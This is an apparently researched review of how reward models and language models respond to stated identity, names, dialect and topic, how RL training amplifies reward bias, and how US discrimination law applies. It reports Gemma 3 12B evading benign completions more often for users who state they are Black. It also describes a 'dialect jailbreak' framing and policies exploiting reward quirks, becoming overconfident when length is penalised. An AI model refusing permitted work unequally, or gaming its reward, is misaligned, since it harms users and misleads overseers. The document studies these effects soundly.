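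| Prefix on the better response | Prefix on the worse response | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am white." | "I am black." | −10.2 |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | +7.2 |

The prefix changed the outcome in a substantial minority of cases. On a human resources forum, prefixing the better response with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

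The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit data preferred responses with an identity prefix to responses without one. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which machines wrote the responses, preferred no prefix and tended to favour "I am white." over "I am black." The difference in how the models treated prefixes makes some sense, because a Reddit user who mentions her identity may have relevant experience, while a chatbot that claims to be a woman is saying something false. This doesn't explain why the Reddit models preferred prefixes that identified the writer as a woman to those that identified the writer as a man.

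Training on copies with random prefixes removed most of the effect. The trained model gave the higher score to responses prefixed with "I am a woman." and "I am a man." about equally often, though it still tended to score responses with no prefix higher. Kumar and colleagues show that stated identities shift scores and that training can remove the shift for the cues it covers.

They did not test names or dialect. Training on race prefixes did help with gender prefixes. Invariance may spread from one cue to another, or the model may have learned to ignore any opening sentence that begins with "I am", since all the prefixes have that form. A test with names could distinguish these explanations. The stereotype tests that Elle ran on seven reward models also mention the groups explicitly, for example by asking whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, so they don't test names or dialect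 either.

### Stating a group and sounding like one

Research on language models gives reason to doubt that one kind of cue can stand in for another. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race, but negatively when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was sharpest in models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. This suggests that such training taught the models what to write about race without changing how they treated the dialect.

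Haq and Saldías made a similar comparison with two newer models. They gave each model the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences to complete. In some prompts the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others the instruction was in African American Language or Singaporean English. One model, Gemma 3 12B, often failed to complete the sentence, and did so about 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. This gap nearly vanished when the instruction was in African American Language.

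Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. The counts don't support that name for African American Language. Of 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 evasions when the user claimed to be Black, 116 when the instruction was in the dialect, and 95 when it was in standard English with no stated identity. Evasions therefore fell because the user's race was not stated, whether or not the instruction was in dialect. The experiment also used only one wording per dialect, such as one beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the results may not hold for natural speech. The experiment still shows that a model's response to a stated race does not reliably predict its response to a dialect.

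Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked three language models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. Each prompt signalled the user's group in one of four ways: a first name in the assistant's memory, a translation into dialect, an earlier conversation with someone from the group, or an outright statement.

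For each cue, the team recorded how the answer to each question changed compared with no cue, then correlated the changes between pairs of cues. Two lists of Black names produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of about 0.99. The changes from names and stated race matched fairly well (0.84), but those from dialect matched the other cues poorly (0.49 on average). When the type of cue stayed the same and only the group changed, the correlation was 0.98, so a name in the assistant's memory changed the answers in much the same way whether it suggested a Black or a white user.

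The small differences between groups often changed direction with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and kind of advice, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, both by more than chance would explain. In 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, an auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported.

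Names and stated race seem to affect reward models in similar ways, so invariance training on swapped names may change a model's response to both while leaving its response to dialect almost unchanged.

When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo 2, one of the three models, to predict the user's race, it never predicted "Black" from the dialect. Yet its answers differed by dialect more than any other model's. On the three kinds of advice, its average outcomes for prompts in the dialect were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 times those for prompts in standard English.

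In Prince and Schwarcz's terms, such a model reacts to the grammar itself and not to the race the grammar suggests, so removing information about race from its internal representation might change nothing. This evidence is limited, because a model's guess about a user's race doesn't reveal everything it has picked up. For example, OLMo 2 recognised Black users only 65% of the time even when the prompt stated their race.

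Part of the dialect effect may come from reading level, which was lower in the translations than in the originals and predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and advice. A white applicant who writes in short, plain sentences might get the same treatment.

### Topics of conversation

A bank's assistant may remember what a customer asked last week, and the topics people raise differ somewhat between groups. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took about 34,500 real conversations whose users had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They added questions about salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of three language models.

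The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's group did. The models recommended higher salaries after talk of luxury travel and lower ones after talk of job searches or tight budgets, even though the salary question described the same job. Recommendations differed by up to \$20,000 between individual conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged \$342 and never exceeded \$883. On the other questions, the largest gap between groups was about two answers in 50.

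Whether topic is a proxy depends on its capacity to stand in for a protected attribute as well as on its use. The models clearly used it, but its capacity seems weak. Younger users do talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of users' demographic attributes fell by only about 15%. If a reward model behaved this way, most of the harm would fall on people who had mentioned a job search, whatever their age.

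An instruction to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with the political questions. This is a weak test of invariance because the model was prompted, not trained, to ignore them. The instruction failed on the other questions because it concerned who the user was, while the answers depended mostly on what she had been talking about. It is also unclear what a bank should want here. A lender can infer something about an applicant's income from a job search, but the search has no bearing on the salary a software engineer with a particular offer should ask for.

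### Biases in favour of women and minorities

Cues do not always work against the groups that discrimination has usually harmed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for features that change a language model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. One model read 30 sample applications and proposed features that might matter. The team then had a model write two versions of each application, one with a proposed feature and one without it, and counted how often the decision changed.

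Seven models from 2025 were tested on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. All 22 gender effects found favoured women, and all 21 race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Several of these effects are the same bias counted more than once, for example when changing a first name and changing a pronoun both helped women. The table shows the effects on loans.

| Feature of the application | Increase in approvals (percentage points) | Models affected |
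|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | 1.5 to 2.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Applicant belongs to an ethnic minority | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2 of 7 |
| Applicant belongs to a minority religion | 3.7 | 1 of 7 |
| Proficient English | 2.1 to 4.8 | 3 of 7 |
| Formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 | 2 of 7 |

The totals exclude any bias that appeared in a model's stated reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues also warn that other features of the applications could affect the direction of the results. But the direction was the same across models from several companies, and it matches what Tamkin and colleagues found in Claude 2.0.

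The last two rows matter most for proxies. Gemma 3 12B approved women 2.1 points more often than men, and applicants with proficient English 3.5 points more often than those without. English proficiency is a proxy for national origin, which US lending law protects. If developers made such a model invariant to sex but not to writing style, a woman who had recently immigrated and lacked proficient English would lose the advantage she had from her sex while still being penalized for her English. She would be worse off, although the change would end the unequal treatment of men.

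These experiments tested language models, so they can't establish whether a reward model caused the effects. They do show that an auditor should record the direction of every effect. Wang and colleagues' remaining race score of 0.213 could reflect a bias against Black applicants or in their favour, and each would need a different response.

### From scores to harm

None of these experiments tracked whether real applicants were denied loans. The closest evidence of harm concerns people who use assistants themselves. Mire and colleagues cite studies in which speakers of African American Language described feeling frustrated and excluded by speech recognition and chatbots. Some switched to mainstream English in advance to get better results, which is a burden even when the final answer is good. A reward model that is less accurate in their dialect could add to this burden.

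Steering replies towards mainstream English is a less clear case. In a study by Finch and colleagues, which Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some users may therefore prefer the replies that reward models favour. Mire and colleagues object that such steering treats the dialect as deficient, but that is a moral objection, which a difference in scores can't settle.

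Small effects can add up in decisions about other people. If a bank decides 100,000 applications and half come from women, a difference of 2.1 percentage points in their approval rate affects 1,050 women. But whether each change is a harm depends on whether the applicant could repay. Refusing an applicant with poor English a loan she could have repaid clearly harms her, while approving a loan she can't repay may leave her worse off than refusing it.

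### What a decisive test would look like

A better test would train three kinds of reward model on the same preference dataset: an ordinary one, one with a penalty based on words that name a group, and one with a penalty based on each writer's real group. From the worked example of the bank, we would expect the second model to still respond to dialect and the third mostly not to. If both still respond to it, the penalty itself is at fault and not just the keyword lists.

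The test should use margins. Let $g_c$ be the average margin for "approve" on letters in which cue $c$ suggests one group, minus the average on matching letters in which it suggests another. The share of the gap that survives invariance training is then

$$s_c = \frac{g_c^{\text{invariant}}}{g_c^{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

An $s_c$ near 0 means training removed the effect of the cue, and a value near 1 means training left it unchanged. A negative value means training reversed the bias. If we treat Wang and colleagues' scores as gaps for illustration, the unconditional penalty gives an $s_c$ of about 0.13 for stated race, 0.39 for gender suggested by a name, and 0.93 for race suggested by a name. The ratio is unreliable when the original gap is close to zero, so researchers should report both gaps as well.

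The letters should contain several cues for each group, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, with a separate result for each cue. Speakers of the dialect should write the dialect letters. Half of the pairs could start from a letter in mainstream English and half from one in the dialect, so that neither version is always the rewritten one. Another set of letters should have equally unusual grammar that belongs to no group. If a reward model lowers its scores for those letters just as much, it probably penalizes unfamiliar grammar in general. That would still disadvantage speakers of the dialect, but more varied training data might fix this.

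Researchers could easily produce enough letters. If the difference in margin between matching letters has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 800 pairs would give them an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.05. But more letters can't correct for random variation between training runs, so researchers would also have to train each kind of reward model several times and report how much the results vary.

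Researchers would also need to know what the raters were reacting to. They could simulate raters with a known prejudice, for instance against a surname but not against dialect, and check which effects the reward model learns. A second round with real raters would show whether the result still holds. To measure harm, the team could then train a policy on each reward model and give it letters from past applicants whose repayment records are known. They could count how many applicants who repaid their loans the policy rejects in each group, which would show whom the remaining bias harms.

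## Whether training a model on the reward brings the bias back

A reward model can pass an audit and still produce a biased assistant, because the auditor scores a fixed set of responses and training leads the assistant to write others. Suppose the bank finds that the margin between "approve" and "decline" never depends on the applicant's sex. The assistant can also write "approve with a co-signer". Before training, it gives strong applicants this answer 0.1% of the time, whatever their sex, and plain "approve" otherwise. The reward model scores the two answers equally on men's letters but scores the co-signer answer 1 point higher on women's. If $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.1, the exact solution for the policy multiplies the odds of the co-signer answer on women's letters by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The trained assistant then gives that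 answer to about 96% of strong female applicants, but still to only 0.1% of strong male applicants. An audit of 500 responses sampled before training would have a 61% chance of containing no co-signer answers.

This could not happen if the margins between all possible answers were the same for men and women. But even with equal margins, training can widen an existing gap in approval rates. If the assistant approves 10% of men and 5% of women before training, and training multiplies everyone's odds of approval by 10, it approves 52.6% of men and 34.5% of women afterward. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 18, although men's odds are still 2.1 times women's.

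### How ordinary training widened the gaps

To see how much bias training adds, Demir and colleagues began with a model that had very little. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person. They then trained it with GRPO on pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race or gender, using only pairs they thought deserved the same answer. Another model, Kimi K2.5, had made the pairs from public datasets by swapping an existing description or adding a short one.

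The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. To check how it reacts to a swap, the team had the starting model write 16 responses to each prompt, kept those that contained no words to swap, and scored each one under both versions of the prompt. In the table, a positive number means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

| Swap | Average difference | Average size, ignoring direction | Comparisons that favoured the white or male prompt | Average for responses to the white or male prompt | Average for responses to the black or female prompt |
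|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | 0.508 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | 0.437 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

GRPO depends on the difference between the last two columns, which is 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender. This is how much the margin between a response written for one group and one written for the other changes when the prompt changes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution would turn these differences into sixfold and eighteenfold changes in relative odds. Demir and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which would make the preference almost absolute if training reached the exact solution, but they stopped after 1,000 steps.

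The last two columns also suggest that the starting model wasn't perfectly invariant. If it had written the same responses to both prompts, the columns would match apart from sampling error.

Normalising rewards within each prompt doesn't solve the problem. GRPO turns each response's score $r_i$ into a training signal

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the responses to that prompt and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose a warm answer scores 6 and a plain list scores 4 when the prompt mentions a woman, and the scores are the other way round for a man. Both prompts average 5. The warm answer gets a signal of +1 for the woman and −1 for the man, so the policy learns to answer them differently, and nothing in the calculation compares the two prompts. Dividing by $s$ can also magnify a small bias. If the two answers score 5.2 and 5.0, the signals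 are again +1 and −1.

Ordinary GRPO training made the model more helpful and more biased. The gap between groups grew on Tamkin and colleagues' decision questions, and accuracy fell on questions that call for equal treatment. Three language models also graded the open-ended answers on whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability would stay the same for the other group, and on whether the answer commented on race or gender unprompted. Ordinary training lowered all four scores. But on BBQ, the multiple-choice test for stereotypes, the trained model scored as more accurate and less biased than the starting model, so a developer who relied on BBQ alone would have missed the increase in bias.

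These results come from one small policy and one reward model, and the graders' agreement beyond chance was only fair. The reported gaps on the decision questions cover stated race and gender, not names. The most important limitation is that the reward model was not trained for invariance, so the experiment shows that training amplifies a sensitivity the reward already had, not that bias returns after developers remove it.

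### Four ways to compare the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four changes to training that each link the two prompts in a pair. Below, $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are responses to them, and $\tau(y)$ is $y$ after the word swap.

Response Matching penalises differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts, including harmless ones such as pronouns. It didn't prevent serious differences. One trained model described a male change management executive's job in mostly general terms but made the female executive a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". The average word-by-word difference was below 0.01, near the minimum of zero. The method did well on forced choices but trailed in open-ended answers, which began alike and then diverged.

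Reward Symmetrization gives each response the average of two scores:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y) + r(x',\tau(y))\big].$$

A response loses credit if it scores well only under the prompt it was written for. But the method doesn't penalize unequal scores, so a response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other beats one that scores 5 under both. Training reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender, perhaps because such commentary scores well under both prompts.

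Reward Expectation Matching penalises the squared difference between the average scores of the two sets of responses. Skywork's constant preference for white and male prompts gives two equally good sets of responses different averages. The penalty would then push the policy to write worse answers for white or male users and better ones for black or female users until the averages matched.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. It takes the responses written for a man, changes "he" to "she", and scores them as answers to the woman's prompt. If they average 5.6 and the responses she actually got average 5.0, the man's answers would have served her better. Training makes the same comparison under the man's prompt and minimises

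$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Any constant that belongs to a prompt appears in both averages and cancels.

This objective still depends on what the reward model can detect. If the policy steers women towards nursing and men towards medicine, and the reward model scores both answers equally, the objective is zero and training leaves the steering in place. Doubling the objective's weight narrowed the gap on the decision questions but lowered the general reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the graders' scores.

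The fourth method received the highest grades, and all four reached about the same general reward as ordinary training. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none preserved the starting model's invariance. Even with the fourth method, responses written for a person's own group outscored the rewritten responses for the other group by 0.41 to 0.97 on average, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that raters would choose the own-group response 60% to 73% of the time. When the team expanded the training data to include prompts for which race or gender is relevant, the gap on the decision questions ended as large as under ordinary training. The starting model is a demanding benchmark, though, because it was invariant but unhelpful.

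### When a correction shifts the problem

Developers could instead correct the reward model before they train the policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this may only replace one bias with another, because once a correction removes the reward for one feature, the policy can earn more reward through a related one. They call this reward bias substitution.

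Their main experiment concerns length, because reward models tend to favour long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. The table gives averages over four training runs for each value of $\lambda$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Response length (tokens) | Trivia questions correct | Stated confidence | Multiple-choice questions correct |
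|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also answered fewer trivia questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. A plausible explanation is that the model dropped hedges because they add length and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this directly.

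The model became overconfident, mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy widened by 19 percentage points, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of them. The accuracy figure for the strongest penalty is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that the pressure moved onto confidence.

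A second experiment, which is more relevant to the independence penalty, tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues on five reward models. The correction cut the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy's responses compete only with other responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model it went from +0.07 to −0.14, so the correction turned a preference for long answers into a stronger preference for short ones. An independence penalty on raw scores also pools different prompts, so it too could fall while the dependence within prompts stays the same or grows.

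This outcome can be avoided. Another correction, which members of the same team helped develop, moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models. For four of them, it also improved the choice among 64 sampled responses.

### Why audit scores can't settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from audit data alone can always tell a successful correction from substitution. Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features of a response. To make it concrete, call them length, confidence and accuracy, and suppose that only accuracy has real value. The developers remove length from the reward. What happens next depends on how the three features go together in the responses of the model they are about to train. If $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in those responses, and $\rho_{LA}$ the correlation between length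 and accuracy, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = -\frac{\rho_{LA}}{\beta}.$$

The table shows four starting models, with $\beta = 1$.

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LA}$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement that hides a new bias |
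| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In all four cases, the auditor has the same reward model, the same correction and the same fixed set of responses. Every score she calculates from them must therefore be the same, even if she knows the true quality of each response. (The original proof uses a positive $\rho_{LC}$, which makes confidence fall. Its definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, and the argument works equally well with the sign reversed.)

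The proof assumes that the audit responses do not come from the model that the developers will train. An auditor who samples from that model and knows $\beta$ can estimate the result of training by weighting each response by how much more common training will make it. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that are rare in the sample, like the co-signer answer.

To test how a correction affects what policies write, developers train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one. They then compare the true quality of the responses and every other feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison distinguishes the four results. A version that needs less compute uses each reward to pick the best of several sampled responses instead of training policies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different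 starting models, since a correction may succeed with one and fail with another. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported all the necessary evidence.

Even this test covers only the features that developers think to measure. It also requires a measure of true quality, which developers of a general assistant often lack.

### From length to race and dialect

The substitution experiment tested length and confidence, not protected attributes, so we can only infer that removing race from a reward would shift the pressure onto dialect. In the worked example of the bank, refitting the reward model without the applicants' group more than doubled the weight on dialect, which supports the inference for that kind of correction. But this shift happened in the reward model, before any policy training, and it doesn't happen if the developers remove the group and leave the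 other weights unchanged.

A policy can write shorter or more confident responses, but it can't change the race or dialect of the person who wrote the letter. If the only possible answers are "approve" and "decline", subtracting race from the margin doesn't increase the effect of dialect.

Substitution is more plausible in longer answers. A reward model that no longer favours tailoring replies to a stated race might still favour simpler words or a more cautious tone when the letter is in African American Language, and the policy could learn to use them. The results for Reward Symmetrization, which reduced stereotypes but added commentary, look somewhat similar. However, ordinary training scored even worse on unrequested commentary, so the method itself didn't worsen that fault. A direct test would compare policies trained with and without a correction for race on letters written in dialect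 that never state a race.

### When fairness carries over to the policy

Choi and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They present a theorem that a policy trained on a reward with their group constraints is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error:

$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi_{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest gap between groups, and $\varepsilon$ is the optimisation error left after training the reward model. Both policies must start from the same reference model and use the same $\beta$, and both reward models must learn from the same data. The theorem only compares the two policies, so even if it holds, the fairer one may still be more biased than the reference model.

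The proof goes from the fact that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in the policy's probabilities to the conclusion that a smaller gap between groups in the reward must produce a smaller gap in the policy. This doesn't follow if the reference model already treats the groups differently. Suppose it approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and $\beta = 1$. If the reward's margin for "approve" is the same for both groups, men's odds of approval remain 2.25 times women's. If the margin is 0.81 on women's letters and zero on men's, the reward is unequal but both approval rates become 60%.

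For fairness to transfer to the policy, the reward must also be fair on the responses the policy later writes, but the constraints apply only to recorded comparisons. Even a reward that satisfies them can reproduce the raters' prejudice.

A second result from Choi and colleagues, which doesn't rely on the doubtful step, shows that the policy's gap is at most the reference model's gap plus $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. At a divergence of 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5, the limit is 100 points, so it no longer constrains the gap. Divergence adds up over a response, so a 200-token answer reaches 0.5 with an average of only 0.0025 per token. The limit is therefore more useful for a one-word decision than for a long reply.

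The team used the reward models to choose among multiple-choice answers, or to pick the best of ten sampled responses to prompts that mention various groups, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. With Gemma-2-2B, selecting responses with a constrained reward model cut average toxicity to between 19% and 46% of its level without selection, compared with 71% for the baseline. For the other two language models, the improvement over the baseline was at most about 8 percentage points. Average toxicity doesn't measure the gap between groups, and choosing among ten responses exploits a reward model's faults much less than 1,000 steps of training can. For example, a response that the assistant writes once in 1,000 tries would appear in only about 1% of sets of ten.

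## Whether US law asks for more than invariance

A bank may still break US law even if its reward model has equal margins for every race and sex. Invariance comes close to the legal test for disparate treatment, except that disparate treatment requires intent. It gives much less protection against a disparate impact claim, which can succeed because of a neutral feature such as dialect.

Most of the leading cases fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. So suppose the bank also has its assistant read job applications and answer "interview" or "reject".

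### The "but for" test

The Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) gives a clear modern statement of disparate treatment. Gerald Bostock said the county had fired him for being gay. The Court held that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination, because the employer would not fire a woman for being attracted to men. The test is whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's sex. To apply it, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

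The Court compared a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, which is nearly an attribute swap. This test requires less than full counterfactual invariance, because a career break would appear in both applications.

*Bostock* also shows how a swap can miss bias. Suppose a reward model marks down gay applicants, and an application says "I am a married man" and mentions "my husband". Changing "man" to "woman" and keeping "husband" describes a straight woman, so the margin rises and the audit detects the bias. A rule that swaps every gendered word also changes "husband" to "wife". Both versions then describe a gay applicant, so the margin stays the same and the audit detects nothing. The employers in *Bostock* similarly argued that they would fire gay men and gay women alike. The Court answered that each firing would break the law.

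Two older cases that the Court relied on rule out defenses based on averages. In *Phillips* (1971), a company refused to hire women with young children, although it hired men with young children and tended to favor women overall. In *Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistic was accurate, but any individual woman might die as early as a man. The Court ruled against both employers. An auditor who averages margins over all applications could therefore miss unlawful treatment of mothers. The bank also cannot defend itself by showing that its scores have the same distribution in each group, which many parity methods aim for.

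Invariance requires equal margins, which is stricter than the "but for" test because a margin can change without changing the decision. If the word "woman" lowers the margin for "interview" from 3 to 2.5, the assistant will probably still choose "interview". Invariance is closer to the "motivating factor" test. Since 1991, a Title VII claimant can also win by showing that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the decision would have been the same without it, though an employer that proves it would have made the same decision doesn't have to pay damages.

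### Where intent comes in

Suppose the bank's raters marked women down and the reward model learned to do the same, but nobody at the bank noticed. The model isn't invariant, yet it is unclear whether the bank has committed disparate treatment, because the Supreme Court requires the difference in treatment to be intentional. A claimant could cite a passage in *Bostock* under which an employer who never learns an applicant's sex still breaks the law if it intentionally sets a rule that makes hiring depend on sex. That would help her only if deploying a trained model counts as intentionally setting every rule the model has learned. Her case would be stronger if the bank had audited the model, seen the lower margins for women and deployed the assistant anyway, which gives the bank a reason not to audit the model.

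Intent can also make a neutral rule unlawful. The leading case on the limits of this idea is the Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper Company v. Biggins* (1993). The company had fired a 62-year-old technical director shortly before he had enough years of service to secure his pension. Older workers tend to have more years of service, but the Court called age and years of service "analytically distinct" and held that a claim of age discrimination depends on whether age "actually motivated" the decision. The Court left open a claim against an employer that uses pension status as a proxy for age, for instance by assuming that anyone close to a pension must be old.

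*Hazen Paper* concerned the age discrimination statute, but its reasoning also applies to the other protected attributes. A reward model's use of a feature with proxy capacity is not necessarily disparate treatment.

| What the reward model does | Passes an attribute swap? | Disparate treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks down the word "woman", and nobody knows | No | Unclear |
| Marks down career breaks because raters value recent experience | Yes | No |
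| Marks down career breaks because managers told raters to, in order to hire fewer women | Yes | Yes |

The last two models could produce identical scores, so an investigator could not tell them apart by auditing the scores and would need the managers' emails or the instructions to the raters.

The Trump administration adopted a similar rule about proxies in July 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance for organizations that receive federal money. Hogan Lovells' *Attorney General Bondi issues memorandum regarding unlawful discrimination* quotes the guidance's central sentence, under which an organization cannot legally use a neutral criterion as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The guidance gives "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples. Pillsbury, another law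 firm, quotes almost the same condition about intent from elsewhere in the document. The guidance also covers criteria that an organization selects because they correlate with a protected characteristic.

The guidance mainly targets diversity programs, but its logic also applies to a bank that penalizes a postcode to keep Black applicants out. Direct discrimination under European law, by contrast, doesn't require intent. The guidance has less legal authority than a court ruling, and the Justice Department (2025) described its recommended practices as non-binding.

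It is unclear how officials would find unlawful proxies. A gap between groups is often the first sign of one, and Foley & Lardner's *Attorney General Memo to Federal Agencies Provides Further Insight* asks how the administration can enforce the rule when it has also told agencies not to rely on disparate impact. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that the department didn't explain how it would identify a proxy. The administration's lawyers later gave a partial answer, saying that statistical gaps between groups can still serve as evidence of intent.

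### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

As courts have usually understood them, disparate impact claims don't require proof of discriminatory intent. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

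Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose 300 white and 100 Black applicants, with the same range of qualifications, apply to be bank tellers. Forty of the Black applicants write in African American Language, and none of the white applicants do. The assistant ignores stated race, so it passes every attribute-swap test, but it scores applicants lower for writing in the dialect.

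| Applicants | Number | Interviews | Interview rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Black, writing in mainstream English | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Black, writing in the dialect | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All Black applicants | 100 | 36 | 36% |

Federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Here the ratio is

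$$\frac{0.36}{0.50} = 0.72,$$

so the assistant fails. A gap this large would also arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

The rule of thumb can mislead. With 3,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, rates of 50% and 41% would pass with a ratio of 0.82, even though the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With 60 white and 20 Black applicants, rates of 50% and 35% would fail with a ratio of 0.70, even though the gap could easily be chance. The guidelines cover both cases by making statistical significance relevant too.

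The claimant must also identify the practice that caused the gap, but the 1991 Act lets her challenge a whole decision process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. She could plausibly argue that a trained assistant is such a process when nobody can say which feature its reward model is using.

At the second step, the bank would have to justify its preference for mainstream English, which would be easier for employees who write to customers than for tellers who rarely write anything. The reward model's accuracy wouldn't help the bank much, because the model learned to predict which applications raters preferred rather than how well applicants would do as tellers.

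Invariance training is most useful at the third step. If the claimant's expert retrained the reward model with a penalty for dependence on race, and the new assistant picked equally good tellers while interviewing more Black applicants, that would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. But an outsider rarely has the preference data or the computing power to retrain the model.

### A narrower reading

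In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the federal government, argued for making such claims much harder to win. On its reading, a practice passes the second step if it is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and ordinary hiring requirements count as job related from the start. The alternative at the third step must work just as well and cost no more, and the employer gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt about either. The bank could probably defend its assistant by arguing that clear writing is useful for a teller.

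The Office argues that a broader reading pushes employers to discriminate. Almost every hiring method affects some groups more than others, so an employer that fears a lawsuit may hire by race to avoid a disparity. The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

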